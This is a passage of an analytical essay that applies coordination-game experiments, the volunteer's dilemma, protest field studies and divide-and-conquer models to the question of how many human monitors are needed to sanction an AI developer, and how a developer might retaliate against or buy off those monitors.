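The confidence rule explains much of this. Raising one's number by one step costs 10 cents and returns 20 cents if everyone else's number is at least as high, so a player must be at least 50% confident that all the others will go along. If every possible number of others going along is equally likely, the chance that all of them do is 50% in a pair and about 7% in a group of 15. Pairs should therefore be borderline, and large groups should fail. In the experiment, pairs who stayed together reached the best outcome, but pairs who changed partners every round did not. Later studies found the same collapse in groups of six to 14.

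Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) ran a more direct test in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*. They offered 174 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona a series of choices between a sure sum, from €1.50 to €15, and a risky option that paid €15 if at least a set number of people in the group chose it and nothing otherwise. They also used results from 86 people, mostly members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, who played for smaller stakes at a meeting in Cologne. Nobody learned what the others had chosen until all the choices were over. The sure sum a player gives up corresponds to c, the €15 to v, and R is zero.

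One of these choices matches the first row of the table. The group had ten members, all ten had to take the risk, and the sure sum was €1.50, so a player needed to be 10% confident that the other nine would take the risk. Heinemann and colleagues calculated from the players' decisions that a group drawn at random would succeed 2% of the time in Frankfurt and 24% of the time in Cologne.

A success rate of 2% implies that about two-thirds of the Frankfurt students took the risk, so they were not especially timid. But ten people with that willingness will hardly ever all act. People also differ in their caution, and when everyone is needed, the most cautious person decides the result. If 20 people with the same willingness as the students decided independently and only ten had to act, they would succeed about 97% of the time. The pool should therefore always be much larger than the quorum, even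 if retaliation is unlikely.

### When the pool is larger than the quorum

Heinemann and colleagues varied the quorum and the group size separately, so their results also show what happens when the quorum stays the same and the pool grows. The table uses the choices with a sure sum of €4.50, for which a player needs 30% confidence.

| Quorum | Pool | Smallest pool by the formula | Success in Frankfurt | Success in Cologne |
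|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 88% | 94% |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 14% | 26% |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 7 | 9 | 1% | 13% |
| 7 | 10 | 9 | 88% | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 0% | 4% |

At this sum, the formula separates the groups that succeed from those that fail. With a quorum of seven, adding three people changed the outcome from almost certain failure to likely success.

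The formula is less accurate near the borderline. When the sure sum was €7.50 and five of seven people had to take the risk, the formula required a pool of eight, one more than the group had. The calculated success rate was 13% in Frankfurt, 68% in Cologne and 83% in Barcelona. The Barcelona figure rests on only 28 students, and the Cologne players had less money at stake. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that people in a more homogeneous group may expect more of each other. Whatever the reason, two groups of monitors with the same m, n, c, R and v could behave very differently.

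Players also misjudged their chances in a consistent way. To estimate each player's confidence, the experimenters compared her choices with the value she put on a lottery with a two-thirds chance of winning. When everyone had to take part, 70% of players overestimated the chance of success. When only a third of the others had to, 46% underestimated it and 23% overestimated it. If monitors misjudge their chances in the same way, they will be too optimistic about campaigns that need everybody and too pessimistic about those that need only a few. An organiser could correct the second error by telling monitors how low the quorum is.

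Given their own attitudes to risk, most players would nevertheless have done better by acting on the equal-chances belief than they did with their actual choices. This was true of 78% of players in Frankfurt, 88% in Cologne and 65% in Barcelona.

No one in these games faced retaliation. Players risked only missing out on a few euros, so the experiments test the formula only for R = 0. Players who avoided the lottery also avoided relying on others, and the experimenters expected people to become more cautious as the stakes rose. Monitors who face severe retaliation, such as losing a job or fighting a lawsuit, may therefore need more confidence than the rule specifies, and so a larger pool.

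### When people act more readily than the benchmark predicts

Experience with the same group can have the opposite effect. *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2001) describes a laboratory experiment modelled on a currency attack, later published as *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). In each of 25 sessions, 15 students chose repeatedly between a sure payoff and a risky one. The risky option paid an amount Y, but only if enough students chose it, and the number needed fell as Y rose. In about half of the sessions everyone saw Y, while in the rest each student saw a private reading of Y that could be off by up to ten points. After every round, the students learned how many had chosen the risky option.

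As the theory predicts, nearly all the students used a cutoff, taking the risk when Y or their reading of it was high enough. In most sessions, the number needed to succeed was 15 × (80 − Y)/60. With a sure payoff of 20, the benchmark cutoff for public information is 44. Groups began to succeed when Y was about 40 with public information and 44 with private readings.

With a sure payoff of 50, the benchmark cutoff for public information is 64, but groups succeeded when the risky payoff was about 53 or more. At 53, seven of the 15 students had to take the risk, and each gave up a certain 50 for a chance of 53. That is worthwhile only with 94% confidence of success, and by the formula, that would take a pool of more than 100. The 15 students succeeded because they had played together for several rounds and could predict one another. However, no group settled on a cutoff that required more than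 12 of the 15 to take the risk.

The students' cutoffs varied no more between sessions when everyone saw Y than when information was private, although in theory public information allows several equilibria and so makes the outcome harder to predict. The cutoffs were also about 2.5 points lower when everyone saw Y, so the students took the risk slightly more often. The difference is small on a scale of 80 points, but it suggests that publicity is more likely to help monitors act than to confuse them.

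Two-player games give similar results. In an experiment by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross, a risky choice earned 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise, while the safe choice always earned 800. To take the risk, a player needs 80% confidence that the other will take it too, and the equal-chances belief gives only 50%. Players who could not communicate usually failed to reach the better outcome, as the benchmark predicts.

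Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio obtained nearly the opposite result. Their players met partners from the same group of eight over 75 rounds, and the safe payoff changed each round. The benchmark predicts that no player will take the risk when the safe payoff is more than half the prize, but 65% did in the first ten rounds and about 90% did in the last ten.

Devetag and Ortmann, who describe both experiments, conclude from many such studies that coordination failure is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. They point out that people coordinate better when they can talk beforehand, have more rounds to experiment, or start in a small group that grows slowly. Auditors, journalists and campaigners who deal with the same developers year after year get to know one another, and for them the benchmark pool may be larger than necessary. But Devetag and Ortmann's conclusion is too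 hopeful for monitors who have never worked together. An engineer deciding whether to report her employer may face that choice only once, so she is more like the students in Frankfurt, who got no feedback until they had made all their choices.

### Punishing because others punish

In the analysis so far, a monitor cares about the others only because they make success more likely and retaliation less likely. Molleman, Kölle and colleagues (2019), in *People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions*, tested whether people care about punishing together even without these advantages. They put participants in groups of three. Each could keep 5 units or give 2 units to every member of the group, herself included. Two of the three could then punish the third. Punishing cost 1 unit and took 3 units from the target, whether or not the other punisher joined in. The target could not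 retaliate. Each potential punisher stated what she would do if the other punished and if the other did not.

The experimenters ran this with 2,004 people and repeated it with 2,316 more. About four-fifths of the potential punishers never punished. Of the 584 who punished in at least one case, 43% punished only if the other potential punisher did, 32% punished whatever the other did, and 25% punished only if the other did not. Punishing only if the other did was especially common among people who had declined to punish when they did not know the other's choice.

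This supports the assumption that most monitors are more willing to act when others do. It also suggests that the basic model leaves out part of the reason, since punishing alongside someone else was neither safer nor more effective here. In a questionnaire, people who punished only when someone else did tended to say that they wanted to be treated equally with the other punisher. A monitor may therefore join a sanction partly because leaving the burden to someone else seems unfair, which would make a large group easier to assemble than the formula implies.

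But a quarter of the punishers did the reverse and stepped in only when nobody else would. Learning that others are acting would give them a reason to stay out. Because most people never punished, counting everyone who could observe a violation would greatly overstate the pool of likely punishers. The four-fifths figure exaggerates the problem somewhat, since nearly half of the participants in the first study had cooperated and gave others little reason to punish them. Even so, among people who had cooperated and faced someone who had not, only 24% punished when they had to decide without knowing the other's choice. Auditors and regulators, whose job is to impose sanctions, should be more willing to punish than strangers playing for small sums.

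*Conditional punishment* (Li, Molleman and van Dolder, 2020), a follow-up study, removed concern for a fellow punisher as a possible motive. Its 999 participants played in pairs and could pay to reduce the earnings of a partner who had failed to cooperate. About half of them could make their punishment depend on how severely an earlier group had punished, although nothing that group did affected their own earnings. Some punished equally whatever the earlier group had done. Others punished more simply because they knew that punishment was normal, using about 0.8 punishment points when the earlier group had used none and 6.5 when it had used the maximum of ten.

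People who punish only when others do need some people who punish regardless. Li and colleagues modeled a population in which some always punish, some punish only if they think more than half of the others do, and some punish only if they think more than half cooperate. In the long run, cooperation survives if the share who always punish plus half the share who punish conditionally is more than one half. For example, if 30% always punish, more than 40% must punish conditionally. If nobody always punishes, this sum is at most one half, and cooperation is lost in the long run if even a few members never punish.

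## Checking whether more monitors help or hurt

The pool-size formula assumed that only monitors who take part gain from a successful sanction. When everyone gains, monitors may free ride, and a larger pool can make each of them less willing to act.

Suppose that every monitor receives v if the sanction succeeds. One monitor's choice then changes the result only if exactly m − 1 others act, which makes her *pivotal*. She pays c for acting in any case, and R as well if fewer than m − 1 others act. On average, acting pays if

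(chance that she is pivotal) × v ≥ c + (chance that too few others act) × R.

In the game with three monitors, suppose one monitor expects each of the other two to act with probability 0.7. There is a 42% chance that exactly one of them acts and a 9% chance that neither does. Her expected gain from acting is 0.42 × 3 = 1.26 and her expected loss is 1 + 0.09 × 4 = 1.36, so she holds back. No other probability makes acting more attractive, because a lower one makes her more likely to act alone and a higher one makes it more likely that the other two don't need her. If only the monitors who acted benefited, she would act at any probability above 0.47.

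Adding a fourth monitor solved the problem when only participants benefited, but here it makes the problem worse. A monitor who acts can then expect to lose at least 0.36, up from 0.10. Removing the third monitor works better. Agreeing in advance which two monitors will act also works better, provided they trust each other to follow through.

### When one monitor is enough

Sometimes a single report is enough to bring in a regulator. In that case, everyone who saw the violation would prefer that somebody else send it. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed this situation and linked it to the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had observed among bystanders in emergencies.

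Since one monitor is a full quorum, R plays no part. A monitor who acts gets v − c for certain. One who holds back gets v if anybody else acts and nothing otherwise. If all the monitors behave alike, the only equilibrium is one in which each acts with some probability between 0 and 1. At that probability she must be indifferent between acting and holding back, which requires

chance that none of the others acts = c / v.

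There are n − 1 others, so each monitor holds back with probability (c / v)^(1/(n − 1)), and the chance that nobody acts is (c / v)^(n/(n − 1)). The table shows the result when the cost is a tenth of the benefit.

| Pool | Chance that a given monitor acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 3% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |

Whatever the size of the pool, each monitor faces a 10% chance that all the others will stay silent. The chance that nobody speaks up is that 10% multiplied by the chance that she stays silent too. In a pair, she stays silent 10% of the time, so the chance of complete silence is 1%. In a pool of 100, she almost always stays silent, so it is close to 10%.

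This can change whether the developer complies. Suppose a violation is worth $100 million and has a 50% chance of being discovered, and a single report then costs the developer $215 million. The expected loss is about $106 million with two monitors and $99 million with ten, so the developer complies with two monitors but not with ten.

The example needs a developer whose decision is finely balanced, because the chance of silence can never exceed c / v. When c is small relative to v, extra monitors do little harm. When c is half of v, the chance of silence rises from 25% with two monitors to 46% with ten, which would matter to most developers. The monitors also don't benefit from having others present, since each expects a net gain of v − c, the same as if she always acted herself.

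*Let George Do It* quotes a broader claim by the economist Mancur Olson, who wrote in 1965 that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of supplying the best amount of anything its members share. The volunteer's dilemma is one mechanism for this, though its effect is weaker than Olson's wording suggests.

### Volunteers in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested the prediction with groups of two to twelve. A volunteer earned 0.8 whatever the others did. A non-volunteer earned 1 if anyone else volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did. Volunteering therefore cost 0.2, a quarter of the 0.8 that a non-volunteer gained when someone else volunteered.

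As predicted, people volunteered less in larger groups. But the share of groups with no volunteer fell as groups grew, the opposite of the prediction. *Application*, a chapter of an online textbook, fits a statistical model to the same data. The table compares the fitted volunteer rates with the equilibrium rates, and the last column shows how often a group would have no volunteer if its members chose independently at the fitted rate.

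| Group size | Volunteer rate in equilibrium | Fitted volunteer rate | No volunteer in equilibrium | No volunteer at the fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

The fitted model assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the other one. These errors push everyone's volunteer rate towards 50%. In a group of twelve, where the equilibrium rate is only 12%, the errors mostly produce extra volunteers, and one volunteer is enough to provide the benefit to the whole group.

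Individuals also differed more than this model allows. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) offers a theory that fits such differences. It assumes that people dislike not knowing the odds that others will act. Under this theory, the chance that somebody acts may fall as a small group grows, but larger groups contain some people who always volunteer and others who never do, so somebody is certain to act.

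In *Yes, I'll do it* (2019), people played only once, in groups of three to about 100. Individual willingness to volunteer neither rose nor fell consistently as groups grew, and a higher cost of volunteering reduced it only in the smallest groups.

These results are evidence against the fear that a large group of monitors will leave a violation unreported because each relies on the others. They do not show that a large group will report violations reliably when the quorum is high. An occasional impulsive volunteer is enough if only one monitor has to report, but if ten must act together, a lone volunteer only exposes herself to retaliation. The participants in these experiments also did not risk losing their jobs.

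### How sharing the work changes the result

So far, each monitor's cost has been the same no matter how many others joined her. But in practice, ten nonprofits can share a lawyer, and the second employee to confirm a story usually needs less courage than the first. *The Volunteer’s Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) considers a cost that falls steeply as more people volunteer. If the initial cost is low enough, a larger group can be more likely to produce the benefit, even though each member is less likely to volunteer.

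*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models punishment that requires a quorum and burdens each punisher less as more take part. It tries to explain how early human groups came to punish members who would not cooperate, when anyone who punished alone would have suffered heavily for it. In the model, groups form at random from a large population and go through three stages.

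1. Members who are willing to punish signal this, at a cost high enough that nobody gains by signalling and then failing to punish.
2. Each member decides whether to cooperate. Cooperating costs her more than her own share of the benefit, though the group as a whole gains.
3. If enough members have signalled, they punish everyone who did not cooperate. If too few have, they do nothing.

Later rounds repeat the second and third stages, for about 25 rounds in all. When x members punish someone, each punisher loses k / x^a. Boyd and colleagues set a at 2, so the punishers' *total* loss falls as more people join in. If a were 1, the total would be k no matter how many people punished.

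| Punishers | Each pays, if a = 2 | Total, if a = 2 | Each pays, if a = 1 | Total, if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | k | k | k |
| 2 | k/4 | k/2 | k/2 | k |
| 4 | k/16 | k/4 | k/4 | k |

An individual gains from being a punisher only if her group has exactly the quorum of punishers. If there are fewer, she has spent resources on her signal and nobody cooperates. If there are more, the group would have cooperated without her, so she would have done better to leave the punishing to the others. Being a punisher is worthwhile overall only if her gain when cooperation depends on her makes up for her losses in all the other groups she might have joined.

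In groups of 18 where cooperation produces twice as much benefit as the cooperator gives up, punishment cannot last if the quorum is three or fewer. With a quorum of two, for instance, punishing takes so much from each punisher that she loses even when the group needs her to reach the quorum. With a quorum of four or more, there are two stable outcomes. In one, nobody punishes, and a rare punisher is usually in a group that falls short of the quorum. In the other, punishers and non-punishers coexist. This mix is stable because surplus punishers do worse than their neighbours when punishers become slightly too common and more groups exceed the quorum, while punishers do better when they become slightly too rare and more groups have exactly the quorum. But if punishers fall below a tipping point, most groups fall short and punishment disappears.

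Raising the quorum also raises the tipping point, which makes it harder for a population to get started and brings little extra benefit. A quorum of four out of 18 already secures about two thirds of the gains possible with higher quorums. For a coalition of monitors, this favours the lowest quorum at which sanctions are worthwhile, even if more members would be willing to help.

Boyd and colleagues also modelled *second-order free riders*, who cooperate but leave others to punish those who don't. These free riders avoid both punishment and the burden of punishing others, but when they were added to the stable mix, they replaced the non-punishers and left about as many punishers as before. This happened because free riders still depend on others to punish, and punishers still gain in groups with exactly the quorum. A group can therefore include many free riders without collapsing, as long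 as enough punishers remain to meet its quorum.

Much of this fails without economies of scale. If a is 1, punishers must be far more common before punishment becomes stable, so a small group of them is unlikely to establish it. Boyd and colleagues justify a higher value by pointing out that someone whom the punishers greatly outnumber can hardly hurt any of them. A large AI developer, though, can afford to fight twenty nonprofits in court at once, so its monitors may have to create their own economies of scale by pooling evidence, lawyers and publicity. They have none if ten groups each pay for separate tests of the same model.

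The model describes strategies that spread by natural selection. People can talk and plan, so they may reach the better outcome faster than the model implies, but may also abandon that outcome faster if their funding ends.

### What happened when protesters expected a crowd

A field experiment in Hong Kong tested whether people are more likely to join a protest when they expect others to. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, surveyed students at one university a week before the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. They asked the students whether they planned to march and what percentage of the other students surveyed they thought planned to. The true figure was 17%. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure, and two weeks later they asked all the students whether they had marched.

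The news raised some students' expectations and lowered others', depending on what they had guessed.

| First guess | Effect of the news on expected turnout | Marched, among those told | Marched, among those not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | up 4.5 points | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 10 of 288 (3.5%) |
| Above 17% | down 9.5 points | 18 of 248 (7.3%) | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more of the others planned to go than they had expected, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. Across the whole sample, expecting turnout to be one percentage point higher reduced a student's own chance of marching by about half a percentage point. This contradicts the many models of protest in which a bigger crowd always attracts more people.

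Only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, so the evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. Among students who had guessed too high, a few more marchers in the group that received no news would have made the effect much smaller. The direction is probably right, though, because two later studies found the same elsewhere. Universität Hamburg's *Local Protests Increase Reach* (2023) describes a similar experiment with more than 1,500 adults in four German cities before the climate strike of September 2019. People who raised their estimate of the turnout after hearing what others planned were less likely to attend, and those who lowered it were more likely to. In *Political Activists as Freeriders*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues worked with a European party during a national election and found that canvassers did less when they learned that more of their peers would canvass than they had thought.

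Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result in Hong Kong. A large enough march benefits everyone, including those who stay at home. The students also thought the government was more likely to crack down on a larger march. And a student who wants to show her friends her commitment proves more by joining a small march than a large one. The evidence for each reason is only suggestive, but all three could apply to monitors. For example, a developer that would ignore three critics may sue if there are thirty. An engineer whose name is the thousandth on an open letter earns little credit for signing.

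These results are still compatible with the models in which monitors wait for one another. On average, the students first expected about 155,000 people at the march, and no march since 2003 had drawn fewer than 17,000, so none of them had to wonder whether they would be alone. An employee thinking of being the first to speak does have to wonder about that, and learning that nine colleagues will join her could decide whether she speaks. The same person can wait for company when few others are acting and stay at home when many are, as monitors do in the game with shared benefits.

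Cantoni and colleagues expect large crowds to discourage people from joining mainly in long-running movements under governments that tolerate small protests. In a single confrontation that will either topple a regime or end the movement, they expect larger crowds to attract more people. If a crackdown is certain regardless of turnout, a bigger crowd only makes each person safer. For AI monitors, this suggests that an annual campaign for better safety reports is more vulnerable to free riding than a walkout on which everyone's job depends.

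Free riding on one occasion need not permanently weaken a movement. In the same Hong Kong movement, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues randomly gave some students an indirect incentive to join one march (*Persistent Political Engagement*, 2019). Those students were more likely to march again a year later, although their political views had not changed.

### Keeping a large group to its task

Monitors who deal with the same developer for years can discipline one another. A group that always acts on violations might shun members who fail to do their part, which would discourage free riding. Whether this works in a large group depends on how well members can see what the others did.

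*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) begins with a group that learns after each round only whether everybody cooperated. If nobody ever makes a mistake, this is enough to detect shirking in a group of any size, since a single shirker changes the report. Suppose instead that each member fails by accident 2% of the time. In a group of ten, there is an 83% chance that the other nine all did their part, so the report usually still depends on the tenth. That chance falls to 14% in a group of 100 and 0.004% in a group of 500, where somebody else has nearly always failed and one more shirker doesn't change the report.

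Their main result makes this general. Let N be the number of members, δ the weight that each gives to the next round relative to the present one, and C the most information that the public reports can carry about what individual members did. If

(1 − δ) × N / C

is large, cooperation is impossible, and on average members do little more than what suits them at the moment. When the group sees only a total, such as the overall number of complaints filed, C stays roughly fixed as the group grows. Doubling the membership then requires members to be about twice as patient, or to meet about twice as often. When the group sees a separate report on each member, C grows with N and size stops being an obstacle.

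The reports can cover only some members each time. Checking each member at random with a fixed probability and publishing the results works almost as well as any other system that carries the same amount of information.

Collective punishment does much worse. Suppose all the members agree to disband if too few of them act. In a large group, one member's choice will almost never determine whether the group disbands, and accidents can leave too few members acting whatever she does. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the patience needed to sustain cooperation this way grows exponentially with the size of the group. They contrast it with Quebec's maple syrup federation, which has more than 7,000 producers. The federation checks each producer's sales, and can search the sheds, impound the syrup and eventually seize the farm of anyone who breaks its rules. Producers comply because they fear being punished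 individually, not because they fear the cartel would collapse.

Monitors should record who did what. A coalition of 100 nonprofits that publishes only a joint statement cannot tell its active members from its idle ones. If it publishes which members filed a complaint, funders and colleagues can respond to each member. But the developer can read the same list. The coalition can keep the list private and still get the benefit of recording who acted, as long as the members or someone they all trust can see it.

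### A test for telling which case applies

The simplest test is whether a monitor would still join a sanction if she knew it would succeed without her. If she would, more monitors generally help. If not, she joins only when her participation might decide the outcome, and beyond some point adding monitors makes her less willing to join.

The benefit v is the sum of w, which only participants receive, and b, which everyone receives. An auditor's reputation for having caught a violation is part of w, and a safer model is part of b. A monitor who is sure the effort will succeed with or without them gains w − c by joining, so they benefit from joining only if w exceeds c.

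If she considers every number of others equally likely to act, as in the pool-size formula, acting pays when

n × (w − c) ≥ (m − 1) × (w + R) − b.

The condition sets a minimum pool size when w is greater than c. When w is less than c, the left-hand side falls as the pool grows, so the condition sets a maximum instead. The formula is then only a rule of thumb, because Morris and Shin's argument for the equal-chances belief no longer applies.

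The next table applies it to the game with three monitors, where m is 2, c is 1, R is 4 and v is 3.

| Only participants receive (w) | Everyone receives (b) | Pool in which a monitor will act |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4 or more |
| 2 | 1 | 5 or more |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 8 or more |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 32 or more |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | none |

The required pool grows quickly as w falls towards the cost of acting, and no pool is large enough once w is below that cost. If the developer could not retaliate, monitors in the last row would act in a pool of up to four, but none would act in a pool of five or more.

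The cost c should be what a monitor pays when many others are also acting. If ten organisations share a lawyer, c may fall below w even though the same lawsuit would ruin an organisation acting alone. Raising w works equally well. A group whose members free ride can give credit or money to those who take part before looking for more members.

Outsiders often can't measure w and c, but they can use the method from Hong Kong. An organiser can ask monitors what they plan to do, tell a random half the results, and see who acts. If monitors who learn that support is higher than they thought become more willing to act, recruiting more people and publicising their number should help. If they become less willing, the organiser would do better to divide the work into small tasks, each with just enough people to complete it. The result applies only near the level of support that monitors expected at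 the time, so the organiser should test again if that level changes much.

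## Allowing for targeted retaliation and monitors who are bought off

So far the developer has treated every monitor alike, but it can also treat them differently. It can drop one auditor and hire another, or sue one critic and ignore the rest. In this strategy, called *divide and conquer*, the developer harms some monitors while rewarding or sparing others so that they never act together.

### Harming one and sparing the other

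Weingast modelled the tactic with a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler survives unless both groups resist him, so he takes wealth from one group and shares it with the other. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, turned this into a laboratory game with a leader and two responders, A and B. An attack takes 6 from its victim, and half of that is lost. Resisting costs a responder 1, whether or not it works.

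| Outcome | Leader | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader attacks nobody | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| He attacks both, and neither resists | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| He attacks A and pays B, and neither resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| He attacks either or both, and both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If only one responder resists, the attack succeeds and she ends up with 1 less than if she had done nothing.

Attacking both responders is risky for the leader. Each gains 5 by resisting if the other does too and loses 1 if the other doesn't, so resisting is worthwhile if the chance that the other will join is above one in six. If the leader attacks only A, B gets 9 by doing nothing and 7 by helping A, so B does nothing. A then has nobody to resist with, and the leader earns 8 instead of 6.

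The leader doesn't need to pay B. If he left her alone, she would have 8, more than the 7 she would get by helping A. An AI developer that wants to silence one auditor may likewise not have to reward the others, as long as they believe they are safe.

Weingast's answer was to have the same three people play repeatedly. The responders resist every attack, whoever the victim is, but if either ever fails to resist, both stop resisting for good and the leader attacks both from then on. By helping A, B gives up 2 in the current round but gets 8 instead of 2 in every later round. Helping is worthwhile if she values a payoff in the next round at least a quarter as much as the same payoff now.

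But the leader also remembers who did what. If B helps A, he can attack B in the next round and pay A instead. B is then safe only if A helps her in return, and B may not know A well enough to count on that. Cason and Mui therefore expected repetition to help the responders less than Weingast's argument suggests.

### How leaders and responders behaved in the laboratory

The experiment tested this with 522 participants at universities in the United States and Australia. In the baseline, each leader met new responders every round. Other groups stayed together for 50 rounds, for eight rounds, or until the roll of a die ended the game, which took eight rounds on average. In some sessions, the two responders could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist, without being bound by what they said. The table leaves out the first 20 rounds, when people were still learning the game.

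| How long groups stayed together | Leader attacked, no messages | Leader attacked, with messages | Both resisted, no messages | Both resisted, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Until a die roll ended it | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

The last two columns give the share of single-victim attacks that both responders resisted. Leaders soon learned to pick a single victim. In the first ten rounds, both responders resisted 69% of the attacks that targeted them both. After that, about 95% of attacks had only one victim.

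Repetition made leaders less aggressive, but without messages they still attacked in at least two-thirds of rounds on average. When a die roll decided when the game ended, the drop from the baseline was too small to rule out chance. In the six sessions where groups stayed together for 50 rounds without messages, leaders attacked in 41% to 99% of rounds, even though the payoffs were the same in every session.

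Responders had good reason to fear that the leader would turn on them. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the leader attacked in at least six rounds. In nine of these games, only the favoured responder resisted the first attack, and the leader attacked her next in eight of them. In another 13, both responders resisted, and the leader turned on the favoured one in ten. These counts exaggerate the danger because they leave out leaders who gave up when resisted, but a statistical analysis of all the repeated games found the same tendency.

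Resistance by the favoured responder also stopped leaders. In 30 of the eight-round games, the leader tried to divide the responders at least once but later left them alone, and in 26 of those the favoured responder had resisted. A monitor the developer has spared therefore takes a real risk by defending the victim, but her resistance can protect the victim more than the victim's own resistance can.

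To test how much the fear of becoming the next victim mattered, Cason and Mui ran more eight-round sessions in which they shuffled the responders' labels every round. The leader could see that a favoured responder had resisted but couldn't identify her in the next round. Favoured responders now resisted 30.2% of attacks, up from 12.8%, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. The payoffs had not changed, so fear of becoming a target probably explains most of the difference. Joint resistance still failed in about three out of four attacks.

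Messages helped mainly when they came from the favoured responder. When only the victim announced that she would resist, both responders resisted in 1% to 4% of cases, depending on how long groups stayed together. This rose to 12% to 33% when only the favoured responder announced it, and to 48% to 70% when both did. Everybody expects the victim to object, so her message reveals little. The favoured responder has something to lose by resisting, and when she announces that she will, the victim learns that she would not be resisting alone.

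The form of the messages also mattered. In Cason and Mui (2015), *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, joint resistance succeeded 15% of the time when responders could only signal an intention and 58% when they could write whatever they liked. Free wording accounted for more of the improvement than being able to exchange several messages. Letting monitors talk the matter over, instead of only seeing whether others have signed a statement, would put them closer to the responders who could write freely.

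Some favoured responders in the experiments also resisted a leader they would meet only once, even though they would always have earned more by doing nothing, presumably because they disliked what he was doing. They risked only a few dollars, whereas a favoured auditor who defends a rival may risk her main source of income, so auditors would probably resist less often than these responders did.

### Paying monitors to give up their power to act

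A developer can also offer monitors contracts that prevent them from acting later. For example, an auditor might agree to publish nothing without the developer's consent in return for early access to its models. To prevent a quorum of m in a pool of n, the developer must sign up n − m + 1 monitors. That means two monitors in the game with three, and ten if a sanction needs ten out of 19.

The smallest offer a monitor will accept depends on what she expects the others to do. In the game with three monitors, a monitor who expects the sanction to succeed would gain 2 by joining it, so she will not sign for less than 2. If she instead expects the others to sign, she expects the sanction to fail whatever she does. She then loses nothing by signing and will accept almost any offer, however much she would have liked the sanction to succeed.

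Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) used this reasoning in *Naked Exclusion* to explain how a monopolist might keep out a rival. Suppose there are 100 customers and a rival needs 15 of them to survive. If the monopolist persuades 86 to sign contracts to buy only from it, 14 remain and the rival stays away. Each customer would be better off with a second seller. But a customer who expects the others to sign also expects that no second seller will come, so she signs too.

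In a later exchange with critics, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) stressed that such contracts are normally too expensive to be worthwhile and work only under limited conditions. One is that firms need a minimum size to operate. Monitors meet a similar condition whenever their sanction needs a quorum.

Experiments suggest that it matters a great deal whether everyone gets the same offer. In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) let buyers talk to one another before deciding whether to sign. When the seller had to offer all buyers the same terms, talking made it harder to exclude the rival. When the seller could vary the terms, it responded to talking buyers with divide-and-conquer offers, and exclusion was more likely. Timing also mattered in an experiment by Boone, Müller and Suetens, where sellers who approached buyers one after another kept rivals out better than those who approached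 everyone at once. Talking to one another may therefore not be enough to keep monitors from being bought if the developer can make each of them a different offer.

How much would a developer pay? In the $100 million example, each monitor who acts adds $10 million to its expected loss, so it gains by paying any monitor who will stay silent for less. If all 19 monitors in a pool would accept $1 million each, silencing them costs $19 million and leaves the developer with $81 million. When each monitor's price is below $10 million, the developer profits from silencing the whole pool unless

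n × price of one monitor ≥ G.

The pool would need 100 monitors to make buying them off unprofitable at $1 million each, or 20 at $5 million each. Here a larger pool helps even if its members free ride, because the developer has more people to pay. But if each monitor expects the rest to sign, the price falls towards zero and no realistic pool is large enough.

The calculation leaves out the risk that the payments are discovered. Bribing a regulator is a crime, and evidence of it could bring a larger sanction than the original violation. Contracts, research grants and access to models can have the same effect as a bribe, but they are harder to object to because they are usually legal and the developer may have good reasons to offer them.

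### Safety in numbers

Retaliation takes money and attention, so a developer can rarely punish everyone who acts against it. In the basic model, the developer punishes every monitor who acted if the quorum is missed. Suppose instead that it can punish only three monitors, chosen at random from those who acted, and that it does so whether or not the sanction succeeds. Let R be 90 and v − c be 9.

| Monitors who act | Chance that the developer punishes a given one | Her expected loss from retaliation | Her expected gain from a successful sanction |
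|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 90 | −81 |
| 10 | 30% | 27 | −18 |
| 20 | 15% | 13.5 | −4.5 |
| 30 | 10% | 9 | 0 |
| 60 | 5% | 4.5 | 4.5 |

With 30 monitors, each breaks even on average, and from 31 onwards each expects to gain. The safe number is

number the developer can punish × R / (v − c).

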